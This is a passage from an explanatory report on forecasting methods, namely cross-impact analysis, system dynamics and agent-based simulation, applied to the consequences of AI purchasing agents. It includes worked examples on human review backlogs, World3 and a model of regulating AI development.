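| 1 and 2 | 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 | 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275 |

Both calculations describe the same thing, so in ordinary probability they must agree. Here they disagree for every pair, and for events 1 and 2 one answer is nearly twice the other. All twelve conditional probabilities still lie within Gordon's coherence limits, because the limits compare each judgement only with the initial probabilities, not with the other judgement about the same pair.

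Running the matrix hides the contradiction. If no other event interfered, the two events would happen together in 12.5% of plays if the computer always decided event 1 first, and in 24% if it always decided event 2 first. A random order gives about 18%, which matches neither judgement.

One possible defence is that the experts were giving causal judgements. They may have meant that event 1 would have a probability of 0.60 if someone made event 2 happen, which is different from saying that 60% of the futures containing event 2 also contain event 1. Causal effects don't have to be the same in both directions, just as rain makes a street wet but wetting the street doesn't cause rain.

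The chemical-industry example shows how natural this reading is. The experts thought that declining returns on conventional research would raise the chance of chemical research by computer from 0.25 to 0.50, and that research by computer would lower the chance of declining returns from 0.20 to 0.05. These judgements are badly inconsistent as conditional probabilities, since the first implies a 10% chance that both events happen and the second implies 1.25%. But they make sense as causal claims, because poor returns push companies towards computers, and computers then improve the returns, which is a balancing feedback loop.

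The judgements are therefore valid if read as causal, but the standard calculation doesn't work for them. Its coherence limits and its formula for the probability of B without A come from ordinary conditional probability and don't apply to causal effects. If two events influence each other, the analyst also has to say when each happens. "Returns decline by 2028" and "returns decline by 2032" would need to be separate events, with computers coming in between.

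A team should decide whether it wants conditional probabilities or causal effects before it asks anyone for numbers. If it wants conditional probabilities, it can ask about each pair in one direction and calculate the other. In the purchasing-agent case, the probability that A and B both happen is 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, so the probability of A given B must be 0.27/0.3 = 0.9. If an expert finds 0.9 absurd, one of the earlier numbers is wrong. If the team wants causal effects, it should date the events and ask separately what happens with and without each cause. It should not use the coherence limits to check those answers.

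### Cross-impact balances

Another response is to stop using probabilities. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balances in 2001 and published the method in 2006. Critics had objected that expert opinion was too weak a basis for complicated calculations, and *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) offers a simpler calculation. The analyst describes the system by a few factors, each with two or more possible states. Experts then score, usually from −3 to +3, how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of the other factors.

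A scenario consists of one state for each factor. To test it, the analyst adds up the scores that each factor receives from the chosen states of the others. The scenario is consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total than the chosen one. In symbols, for every factor j and every alternative state l,

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

where zᵢ is the chosen state of factor i, and Cᵢⱼ is the score for its effect on factor j.

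Here is an invented matrix for the purchasing-agent case, with three factors and two states each:

| If this holds | Pricing models: shared | Pricing models: varied | Prices: high | Prices: competitive | Investigation: yes | Investigation: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models shared | – | – | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Models varied | – | – | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Prices high | +3 | −3 | – | – | +2 | −2 |
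| Prices competitive | −2 | +2 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Investigation | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 | – | – |
| No investigation | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

In the scenario with a shared model, high prices and an investigation, the shared model gets +3 from high prices, because retailers like a tool that earns them money, and −2 from the investigation, for a total of +1. Varied models total −1. High prices total +2 − 1 = +1, compared with −1 for competitive prices. An investigation totals +2, compared with −2 for no investigation. The scenario is consistent because each of its states has a higher total than the alternative.

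Only one other of the eight possible scenarios passes the test, the one with varied models, competitive prices and no investigation. The market tends towards one of two stable conditions, and a shared pricing model and high prices sustain each other even under investigation, which a list of separate probabilities would not have shown.

Weimer-Jehle's example has five acquaintances who each agree, disagree or are indifferent on a public question. Of the 243 combinations of opinions, two are consistent. In both, Tom's and Ray's opinions are linked, although neither influences the other directly. The analyst can also start from an inconsistent scenario and move every badly supported factor to its best-supported state, repeating this until nothing changes, which takes five rounds in the example. With some matrices, the process never settles and repeats a cycle instead.

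### Why consistent scenarios can understate risk

The consistency rule is strict. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, object to using it when safety is at stake. They cite an example from Weimer-Jehle in which only three of 324 scenarios pass. They also construct matrices in which no scenario passes, including one where every factor has a natural order from low to high and the scores rise and fall in step with that order.

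Scenarios that the rule excludes can still happen. In the small matrix above, it excludes the scenario with a shared model, high prices and no investigation, which is arguably the worst of the eight for households. The rule excludes it only because high prices make an investigation more likely, but authorities don't always investigate when they should. Using the probabilities from earlier in this section, the chance of this scenario is 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.4, or about 11%. The two consistent scenarios together have only about a 50% chance, though the comparison is rough because the matrix includes feedback that the earlier probabilities left out. A company that looked only at the consistent scenarios would conclude that high prices always bring an investigation.

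To calculate the total risk, an analyst multiplies each scenario's probability by the chance of harm in that scenario, then adds the results. Leaving scenarios out can only lower the total, unless the analyst raises the other terms to compensate. Salo and colleagues accept that a careful analyst can compensate by adding dangerous scenarios, but the method has no test for whether the additions are enough.

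Their remedy keeps all the scenarios and returns to probability. Experts answer the question "How many times more likely does this outcome become if that one occurs?" The answer is the ratio

C = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

In the purchasing-agent case, the ratio is 0.27/0.18 = 1.5, so A makes B 1.5 times as likely and B makes A 1.5 times as likely. This symmetry rules out the contradiction in Gordon's table, where the ratio for events 1 and 2 is 1.25 in one direction and 2.4 in the other.

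Experts can give ranges instead of single numbers. Each range limits which probabilities the scenarios can have, and a computer searches for the highest and lowest total risk within those limits. Suppose the company's experts will say only that the ratio for A and B lies between 1.2 and 1.6. The chance that both happen is then between 0.216 and 0.288. That risk is acceptable if the company can tolerate 0.3 and too high if it can tolerate only 0.2, but if its limit is 0.25, it needs better information to decide. Salo and colleagues also advise checking each new answer against the earlier ones during the interview, because a mistaken answer is hard to find in a large set that turns out to be contradictory.

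One demonstration of the method models a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium, with nine factors and 1,152 scenarios. Risk here means the probability that the radiation dose exceeds a safety threshold, and the numbers are illustrative, not a judgement on the real site. Using only the probabilities of the separate factors, the highest possible risk was 0.576. Adding cross-impact ratios for the factors that influence each other reduced it only to 0.571. Six factors are not influenced by any other factor in the model, and specifying that these were almost independent of one another reduced it to 0.427. Experts tend to concentrate on the connections they know about, but in this example the connections they could rule out reduced the highest possible risk much more. Analysts should not assume that AI agents sharing a model are nearly independent without testing it.

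This approach requires an estimate of the harm in every scenario, and ten factors with five states each produce nearly ten million scenarios. The ratios also describe association, not causation, so they put bounds on a risk without showing how a policy would change it.

Users of cross-impact balances reply that they aren't trying to measure risk. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, states that his version gives neither scenario probabilities nor conservative risk bounds. He describes it as structured expert judgement for exploration and stress-testing, and warns that some users have expected too much of it. He also tries to recover some of the neglected futures by running the analysis with sudden shocks, alternative matrices and randomly varied scores. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that a company making a release decision can't use the method to show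 that an outcome is too unlikely to worry about. The company can still use it to discover, for example, that high prices and shared software may lock each other in.

### Language models as the expert panel

Cross-impact studies take much of experts' time, so researchers have begun to replace the experts with language models. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to simulate a panel of five specialists on Germany's energy transition. The model generated a debate among the five roles and recorded one agreed answer for each item. It was instructed to be critical and not to agree too quickly.

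The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which required 1,890 scores, far more than most human panels would complete. The panel also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5, and the computer varied low-confidence scores more widely across 10,000 runs, each covering 2025 to 2050. Ten simulated stakeholders, such as "Industry" and "Civil Society", then picked one pathway, and three more simulated experts turned it into numbers for energy models. The transcripts exceed 250,000 words. Ross and Ross say the approach can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months.

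Ross and Ross did not compare the panel's scores with those of human experts or with later events, so the study shows that the procedure runs, but not that its judgements are good. Readers can inspect the reasoning in the long transcripts, but a fluent argument for a score is weak evidence that the score is right. One model played all five roles, so the panel does not provide five independent opinions. Ross and Ross suggest that different models could play the different experts, which might help a little.

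Some of the results also come from the set-up. The stakeholders were instructed to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050, so their choice of one is weak evidence of what stakeholders want. In the chosen pathway, climate policy tightens in 2045 because of a random transition in that run, so the tightening isn't a finding about politics. Ross and Ross caution that a consistent scenario can still make an incoherent story, and recommend that people check the results at selected stages.

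For the purchasing-agent company, a simulated panel is probably most useful for deciding which cells of the matrix people should judge. The company could have several different models fill in the same matrix, then give retail specialists the cells where the models disagree about whether an effect is positive or negative, along with a random sample of the others. The specialists would judge these cells without seeing the models' answers. If they often disagreed with answers that all the models shared, the company would know not to trust the models on the unchecked cells.

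### The forecasting record

Cross-impact analysis is 60 years old, which should be long enough to test how well it predicts events, but scored forecasts are very hard to find.

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried the method in the 1970s. Heuer (1978), in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*, describes the programme, which he ran as head of the agency's Methods and Forecasting Division. His staff first tested cross-impact analysis by forecasting events in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, and the technique was "very well received by the country analysts." A chapter on the Rhodesia study appears in Heuer's *Quantitative Approaches To Political Intelligence* (1979). Heuer's account gives no accuracy score for cross-impact analysis. The division did follow up another technique, a model of political violence in Thailand, Argentina and Ethiopia, by updating its estimates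 monthly for six months to see whether it could predict changes, with mixed results. The warm reception in the Rhodesia test shows that analysts found cross-impact analysis useful for thinking, but not that it made them more accurate.

A year later, Ralph Schindler, a US Navy lieutenant, compared several versions of the method as aids to decisions in a crisis. In *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (1979), he tried one of them on a hypothetical crisis in South Asia, so there was no outcome to score it against.

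Cross-impact analysis assumes, at least in some applications, that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones. Gordon's manual calls this assumption "unproved". Salo and colleagues propose going back to old cross-impact studies and counting how often the outcomes matched the stated ratios. The evidence for related methods is also thin. A review by the European Environment Agency found little compelling evidence for the large claims people make about scenarios, but some signs that scenarios help organisations make more robust decisions. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* reports good evidence for human forecasting and quantitative prediction but scant evidence for foresight methods. It attributes this to the foresight field's little interest in testing itself, and treats it as a reason for caution rather than for rejecting the methods.

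Conditional forecasts are hard to evaluate partly because their conditions may never occur. If most retailers never adopt one pricing model, nobody will learn whether 0.45 was a good estimate of what would have followed. Only the 0.075 estimate gets tested, and a single outcome is weak evidence of its accuracy. Scoring the method properly would take many matrices of dated events that someone can check.

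The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a cross-impact analysis for AI. The researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with an excellent forecasting record) which events would change their minds about a single outcome, human extinction caused by AI before 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria. One question is whether by 2030 AI systems will cause any of several large civic harms, such as keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A conditional tree is in effect one column of a cross-impact matrix. It covers how each event would change the probability of the outcome that matters most, but leaves out most of the connections among the events.

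Eight superforecasters then gave the probability of each event and said how their estimate of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. From this the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which depends on how far the answer can be expected to move a forecast. A simplified version uses the average size of the change. In the purchasing-agent case, learning whether A happens moves the probability of B from 0.3 up to 0.45 (with probability 0.6) or down to 0.075 (with probability 0.4):

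0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.18

Now suppose that a merger of the two largest retailers would raise the probability of B to 0.7 but has only a 5% chance of happening. The same calculation gives 0.04. The merger would be more dramatic news, but the company will probably learn more by watching which pricing models retailers buy.

McCaslin and colleagues compared a subset of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative, and nine of their 13 questions scored higher than all ten of the popular ones. Only eight forecasters took part, and the task was hard, with tiny probabilities, distant dates and little time for each answer. Above all, the scores measure how much the forecasters expected to change their minds, not whether they would be right to. The researchers propose checking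 whether forecasters update as they said they would, starting in 2030, when the first questions resolve. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the public forecasting website Metaculus, has also opened four of the most informative questions to anyone.

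## System dynamics: modelling feedback and delay

System dynamics is a method for modelling quantities that build up over months, such as a backlog of unanswered complaints or a shortage of skilled staff. Many second-order consequences are of this kind, but cross-impact analysis deals only with events that either happen or don't. The modeller writes down what accumulates, what makes it rise or fall, and how each quantity affects the others. A computer then calculates how the system changes over time.

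Jay Forrester, an MIT professor, set out the method in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). He thought that an organisation's troubles often come from how its own rules and delays interact. A factory that hires when orders rise and dismisses staff when they fall can produce its own booms and slumps, even if its customers buy at a nearly steady rate.

### From a diagram to a simulation

Suppose the purchasing agents flag doubtful purchases, such as an unusually expensive order, for a human reviewer to approve. The company wants to know whether its reviewers will keep up. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The work has six steps:

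1. Draw a causal loop diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign that they move in opposite directions. More flagged purchases make a bigger backlog (+), a bigger backlog leads to more hiring (+), and more reviewers shrink the backlog (−). A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, and any other loop is reinforcing.
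2. Separate the stocks from the flows. A stock is anything that someone could still count if time stopped, such as the purchases waiting for review or the reviewers on the payroll. Flags per day and reviews per day are flows.
3. Write an equation for each flow. Here, the backlog changes each day by the number of new flags minus the number of reviews.
4. Calibrate the model, which means choosing values that make it reproduce past data. The company could estimate the growth in flags from a regional trial, and keep the trial's last few weeks aside for validation.
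5. Test it. Modellers put in extreme values to see whether the equations still make sense, and run sensitivity tests on the uncertain numbers, as in cross-impact analysis.
6. Run policies, by changing a rule that the company controls and simulating again.

### The review backlog

Flags start at 1,000 a day and grow by 5% a week, as households hand over more of their shopping. The reviewers can handle 1,500 a day. The company starts hiring when a backlog appears, and new reviewers take 12 weeks to recruit and train.

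After t weeks there are 1,000 × 1.05ᵗ flags a day. They reach the reviewers' capacity when

t = ln 1.5 / ln 1.05 ≈ 8.3 weeks

From then on, the backlog B grows by the difference between flags and reviews. Twelve weeks later, when help arrives, it has reached

B = 7 × 1,500 × [(1.05¹² − 1) / ln 1.05 − 12] ≈ 45,000

where the 7 converts days to weeks. That is 30 days' work for the original team, and for the first eight weeks there was no backlog at all.

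The company may also add too few reviewers. By week 20, flags have reached about 2,700 a day. If the company has doubled the team, raising its capacity to 3,000 reviews a day, the backlog shrinks by only about 2,400 items over two weeks before daily flags exceed daily reviews again.

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Flags pass capacity after | Backlog when new reviewers arrive |
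|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 weeks | 45,000 |
| Flags grow 4% a week | 10.3 weeks | 35,000 |
| Flags grow 6% a week | 7.0 weeks | 56,000 |
| Team can handle 1,800 a day from the start | 12.0 weeks | 54,000 |
| Recruitment and training take 6 weeks | 8.3 weeks | 10,000 |
| Hiring starts when flags reach 80% of capacity | 8.3 weeks | 16,000 |

Starting with a bigger team makes the backlog worse. The extra reviewers postpone it by almost four weeks, but the company still waits for a backlog before it hires, and by then the number of flags is rising faster. Hiring earlier works much better and needs no extra staff at the outset. Halving the delay cuts the backlog by more than three-quarters, because the gap has less time to build up and stays smaller.

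### Adding the loss of skill

Reviewers who face a large backlog will probably rush, but the model so far treats them as working equally well however long the queue is. When they rush, they skip the second looks and the feedback from colleagues that keep their judgement sharp, and some of their mistakes lead to complaints, so someone has to review those cases again.

The model can include skill as another stock. Skill starts at 100% and falls by 1% a week for every 10,000 purchases waiting. The team's real capacity is its nominal capacity multiplied by its skill. A bigger backlog lowers skill (−), and lower skill increases the backlog (−), so the two negative links form a reinforcing loop.

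When the new reviewers arrive, the backlog is now about 50,000 instead of 45,000, a fairly small difference, but skill has fallen to 83%. If the recruits are no better than the colleagues who trained them, the doubled team can handle only about 2,500 flags a day, while 2,700 come in.

Suppose the company then freezes the rollout, so that flags stay at 2,700 a day. In the model without skill loss, the doubled team clears the backlog in about five months. With skill loss, the backlog keeps growing. This lowers skill further, which makes the backlog grow faster. To clear it, the company would need a team with a nominal capacity of about 4,600 reviews a day, three times the original capacity. The skill-loss loop therefore creates a threshold past which the same late hiring no longer clears the backlog.

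The 1% figure is a guess, so it needs a sensitivity test. Even if skill fell only a tenth as fast, the doubled team would never clear the backlog. That result depends on the assumption that skill doesn't recover while purchases are waiting, which the company should check before refining the rate. The model also needs a minimum skill level, because in an extreme run with a long enough backlog, the equation drives skill towards zero, which wouldn't happen to a real team.

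### World3 and the limits to growth

The most famous system dynamics model is World3, which a team at MIT built for the 1972 bestseller *The Limits to Growth*. It simulates the world from 1900 to 2100 through five linked sectors: population, industry, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, identify two reinforcing loops behind the model's exponential growth. More people have more children, after a delay of 15 to 30 years, and more investment builds more industrial capital, which allows more investment.

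Other parts of the model hold growth back. As resources run down, for example, industry has to put more of its capital into extracting what remains, leaving less for everything else. In the "standard run", which continues the trends of 1900 to 1970, output and population overshoot what the planet can support, then collapse around the middle of this century.

*The Limits to Growth* said that its scenarios were not exact predictions. Several researchers have nevertheless compared World3 with later events, which gives it one of the longest records of any model of this kind.

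In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, Turner (2008) compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the 1972 scenarios. The standard run fitted best, with a typical error below 20% for every variable except the death rate. Some of the agreement was luck, since the model's population matched the data closely because errors in its birth and death rates cancelled out.

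Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the exercise with later data. Her master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), written under her earlier surname, gives the details. She compared data on ten variables with four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 and counted how often each scenario was the closest fit. Ties counted for every scenario involved, and two variables fitted none of the scenarios.

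| Scenario | Main assumption | What happens | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptional innovation | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology and new social priorities | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

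In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Herrington calls the close fit "a testament to the accuracy of World3". But all four scenarios fitted the data fairly well, including one that ends in collapse and one that ends in stability. For several variables, the scenarios diverge only after 2020, and her data stopped before then. Her count of best fits is also fragile. She counted the comprehensive technology scenario as the best fit for human welfare because its rate of change was 42% off, within her limit of 50%, while the two nearest scenarios were 66% and 70% off. She notes that one more year of data could have changed this result.

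The review backlog shows why such a fit proves little. Four weeks after the backlog appears, the versions of the model with and without skill loss both put it at about 4,400 purchases, differing by little more than 1%. No manager could tell from the data which version was right, yet doubling the team and imposing a freeze clears the backlog in only one of them.

Another difficulty is that thirty years of data tested World3's account of growth but barely tested its account of collapse, because the parts of the model that produce collapse had hardly begun to operate. In the model, extracting resources takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half of the resources are gone, and 60% by the time three-quarters are gone. Turner's data put the share still in the ground in 2000 at between 76% and 91%. The model also assumes that pollution must reach 40 times its 1970 level to cut life expectancy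 by 10%, and in 2000 it was at about three times that level.

Turner responds that the sectors are so closely linked that a serious flaw in one would spread and spoil the fit in others. This argument has some force, but the offsetting birth and death rates show that errors can also cancel out. He accepts that full confirmation would require either a collapse or independent evidence about the thresholds.

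Nebel and colleagues refitted World3 with a program that varied 35 parameters, one after another, and kept whichever values brought the model closest to about 50 years of data. This cut the overall error by 18%, and the refitted model shows a collapse from resource depletion starting between 2024 and 2030. However, the lower error does not validate the model, because they measured it on the same data they used for fitting. The fit for human welfare got worse, with twice the error of the business-as-usual scenario.

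Some of the fitted values are also hard to believe. The average lifetime of industrial capital rose from 2 years to 15, and the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 110. The share of the working-age population in the labour force was 102%. An automatic search adjusts any parameter that reduces the error, so a modeller should limit each one to possible values. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peaks is unreliable, and that the model's links are valid only while the curves are rising, because a society in collapse would reorganise itself.

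### Behavioural feedback in COVID-19 forecasts

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a better test, because many teams forecast the same thing every week and the results were soon known. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) analysed 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths in the United States, made by 61 models for 57 locations, one to 20 weeks ahead. The benchmark was a "constant model", which assumes that deaths will stay at their latest level.

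On average, accuracy fell by 8% for each extra week forecast ahead. In the short term, models based on curve fitting or statistical patterns did better than most models that simulated infection. Beyond four or five weeks, the order reversed. The best group at both ranges simulated infection and reset its stocks, such as the number of people currently infected, to match the latest data before each forecast. Only 9% of the modelling groups did this.

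These are associations, and teams that reset their stocks may just be more careful teams. So Rahmandad and colleagues built their own model, SEIRb, to test the features that seemed to help. It sorts people into four stocks (susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed) and adds behaviour, the "b". As deaths rise, people see more danger and take more care, which slows the spread. Once deaths fall, people relax and the disease spreads faster again. This balancing loop, with its delays, can produce repeated waves.

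SEIRb leaves out vaccines, variants, age, hospitals and travel, yet it gave informative forecasts 20 weeks ahead, about as accurate as the best of the much more elaborate models. This is good evidence that a simple model with the right feedback loop can compete with a detailed one. The comparison somewhat favours SEIRb, because Rahmandad and colleagues chose its features after studying forecasts from the same period, while the other teams had to forecast without hindsight. The data also end in March 2021, before the Delta and Omicron variants.

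*Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* distinguishes between models that take changes in behaviour from outside data and models in which behaviour responds to the state of the epidemic. The company has the same choice when it models the purchasing agents. It could assume that 5% of households will switch their agents off in the first year, or it could let the number depend on how many bad purchases people have recently heard about. In the second version, one bad month could drive households away and a quiet one could bring them back. That version is harder to calibrate but can represent a self-reinforcing loss of trust.

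### Verification as a scarce resource

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a theoretical model of the review problem across a whole economy. It is an economic model rather than a system dynamics simulation, but it also uses stocks and loops. In the model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify therefore widens.

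Catalini and colleagues treat expertise as a stock that people build up by doing routine work. When agents take over the work of junior staff, the stock stops filling, which they call the "Missing Junior Loop". In their theory, experts also help train their own replacements when they turn what they know into data.

An example with invented numbers shows how late the damage appears. A firm has 100 experts. Each year a tenth of them leave, and ten trainees replace them. If automation cuts the trainees to two a year, the firm still has 92 experts after one year, a drop that is easy to overlook. After five years it has 67, and a new expert may take years to train.

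Catalini and colleagues also argue that a firm can gain by leaving work unchecked, even when society loses. Suppose reviewing a flagged purchase costs the company 2.00 and prevents an average loss of 5.00, of which 1.50 would fall on the company and 3.50 on retailers and households. Reviewing it would save 3.00 overall, but the company saves 0.50 by skipping the review. Using another AI as the checker may not help, because it can share the agent's blind spots.

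The measured slowdown between writing code and releasing software, where human review was part of the bottleneck, fits the start of this argument, but the rest is theory. Its weakest assumption is probably that verification stays tied to human time. A program can check a formal proof or add up an invoice with very little effort, so the gap need not widen in such fields. Without asking someone, it is much harder to check whether a household wanted an unusual purchase.

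### A model of a pause in AI development

In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, built a system dynamics model of how governments might limit AI development. In the model, advances in AI speed up further advances. They also cause harm, which causes public anger, which leads to regulation that slows development. Lobbying weakens that last link and activism strengthens it. The path from an incident to a rule is long, with loss and delay at each step, so the team concluded that shortening it could matter a lot, including through modest transparency laws.

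A smaller model from the same project asks when a limiter can stop something that feeds on itself. The answer depends on a single ratio, which two equations are enough to reproduce. Let K be the capacity that is growing, L the limiter, and G = K − L the gap between them. The gap drives both:

dK/dt = aG and dL/dt = cG, so dG/dt = (a − c)G

If the limiter responds more slowly than capacity grows (c < a), the gap widens and capacity grows exponentially. If the rates are equal, capacity grows in a straight line. If the limiter responds faster (c > a), the gap closes and capacity levels off. The starting values only change the scale and the timing.

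How much faster the limiter is makes a big difference, because a regulator who is only slightly faster than the growth in capacity stops it very late. If capacity starts at 100 with no limiter and a is 10% a month, capacity levels off at 200 when c is 20% and at 1,100 when c is 11%.

These equations have no delay, which is a serious omission when modelling government. If the limiter responds to the gap as it was more than about six months earlier, even a c of 20% fails. The gap then swings between too little restraint and too much, and the swings get larger. The ratio is a useful first check, but a fast response may still fail if it starts late.

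A larger weakness of the full model is that the team postponed sensitivity analysis for lack of time and suitable tools. Nearly every quantity in the model runs from 0 to 1, where an AI capability of 1 means full human-level general intelligence, and many of the values are judgements. Without varying them, nobody can tell whether faster responses to incidents matter more than, say, weaker lobbying, or only appear to because of the values the team chose.

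### Is the output or the diagram the point?

The team would answer that the simulation was secondary. System dynamics modellers have long disagreed about this. Some build models for the output and treat the diagram as a means of getting it. Others, including this team, think that people learn most from drawing the feedback loops, and use the output to check whether the diagram makes sense. When a run looked implausible, the team questioned the logic behind it.

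Revising a model until its output looks plausible is a reasonable way to learn, but the output then can't count as evidence that the modellers were right. The revisions may also remove surprises, which are the best reason to run a simulation. For example, nobody would see from the diagram of the review backlog that a larger starting team leads to a larger backlog. Like an Agentology diagram, it also can't show how strong each loop is.

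A related complaint is that putting "public anger" into a model as 0.4 gives false precision, because it makes a guess look like a measurement. In 1973, the economist William Nordhaus similarly criticised the work behind *The Limits to Growth* as "measurement without data". Branderhorst replies that the modellers did use historical data to set their numbers, although they did not fit the equations statistically.

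The pause team's more interesting reply is that writing equations shows modellers what they don't know. Someone can write "public concern will lead to regulation" without noticing how much the sentence leaves out. To turn it into an equation, they have to decide how much concern leads to how much regulation, and how long that takes. The team's list of uncertainties grew as its model did.

Both sides have a point, because the people who build the model see every guess that went into it, while an executive who sees only the final graph sees none of them. The purchasing-agent company should therefore report ranges and rely on conclusions that hold when the guesses change. For example, hiring before the backlog appears helps more than starting with a somewhat larger team at all three growth rates in the table. The forecast that the backlog will reach 45,000 does not hold when the guesses change.

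### Models built with AI

Building system dynamics models takes skill and time, and language models can now do some of the work. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on two tasks: turning a written description into a causal diagram, and following a user's instructions about what the diagram should contain. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview had the highest overall score, 92.9%. OpenAI's o1 scored 100% on the first task.

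GPT-4o found every causal link but had trouble assigning plus signs when the quantities were falling. If fewer reviewers means fewer reviews, the link is still positive, because both move in the same direction. People new to these diagrams often make the same error. One wrong sign turns a balancing loop into a reinforcing one, so a problem that corrects itself is modelled as one that keeps getting worse.

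All 11 models are now old, so the scores probably understate what AI can do. More importantly, the test checked whether a diagram matched the text, not whether the text was true, and it involved no equations or simulation. Schoenberg and colleagues also warn that language models learn little from people who rarely write online, such as young children and many older people. For the purchasing agents, that could leave out some of the households least able to notice a bad purchase.

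System dynamics researchers now study AI agents as well as use them. The International System Dynamics Conference's *Conference Proceedings* (2026) list work on AI agents in the policy feedback loop, on how nations' control of agentic AI might evolve, and on how generative AI affects software quality over time. Schoenberg and Sara Metcalf presented BEAMS, a wider benchmark for AI in modelling and simulation.

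Jürgen Strohhecker and Michael Leyer investigate whether agents based on language models mismanage accumulation as people do. People often forget what is already on its way. A shopper who orders detergent, sees an empty shelf the next day and orders again will soon have too much. If purchasing agents do the same, a two-day delivery delay could lead them to order twice for 10 million households, and retailers would mistake the extra orders for real demand. A company can test for this before release by presenting its agents with an empty shelf and an order in transit, then counting how many order again.

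## Agent-based simulation with programmed rules

The review-backlog model treats all the reviewers as one team with one level of skill. This kind of averaging works badly when individuals differ a lot or influence each other, as purchasing agents do if they share product records. An agent-based simulation gives each actor its own rules and information and lets the actors affect one another, so researchers can observe the combined result. In the simulations this section covers, a programmer writes the rules, such as "buy from the cheapest shop that delivers by Friday". Some newer simulations let a language model make each choice instead.

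### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known example of this kind of simulation in 1971, after working it out by hand with coins on a board. In a common modern version, two kinds of household live on a grid with some empty squares. A household moves to an empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind.

Suppose the two kinds are equally common and start in random places, and each household wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be of its own kind. A household with eight neighbours is then unhappy if two or fewer are of its own kind. The chance of that is (1 + 8 + 28)/2⁸ = 37/256, or about one in seven. But each move can leave old or new neighbours with too few of their own kind, so more households move. By the time everyone is content, about 70% of the average household's neighbours are of its own kind, more than twice the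 30% minimum each household wanted.

The model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but not that they caused it in any actual city, since landlords who turn away one kind of tenant could produce the same pattern.

### The steps

For the purchasing agents, the work might go as follows (all numbers are invented):

1. Choose the actors. The company includes its own agents, the retailers' pricing agents and the price-comparison feeds. One simulated household can stand for a thousand real ones to save computing time.
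2. Write the rules: what each actor can see, and what it does in response. The company can estimate its own agents' rules from their logs, but it has to guess the retailers' rules or ask them.
3. Draw the network, meaning who deals with whom or copies from whom.
4. Set the timing. The daily swing in the earlier detergent example arose only because both shops changed their prices overnight, so a careless choice of timing can create an effect or hide one.
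5. Calibrate the unknown values so that the simulation reproduces data from a regional trial.
6. Run it many times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so each one gives a different possible history.
7. Vary the parameters, several at a time.
8. Compare the results with data that played no part in building the simulation, such as sales in another region.

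People often do too few runs in the sixth step. If a shortage of baby formula occurs in 5% of possible histories, ten runs have a 60% chance of missing it (0.95¹⁰ = 0.6). With five hundred runs, the estimated probability of a shortage would be within about two percentage points of the true one. The company should also look at individual runs, because averaging many runs with full shelves and a few with empty ones gives a mild dip in stock that occurs in none of them.

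### How far a wrong record travels

Suppose a purchasing agent picks up a wrong product record, which lists a two-litre bottle as five litres, and passes it to 20 other agents. If each accepts it with probability 0.04, the record gains 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 new believers for each existing one. Every agent that accepts it passes it to 20 more, so the average chain contains

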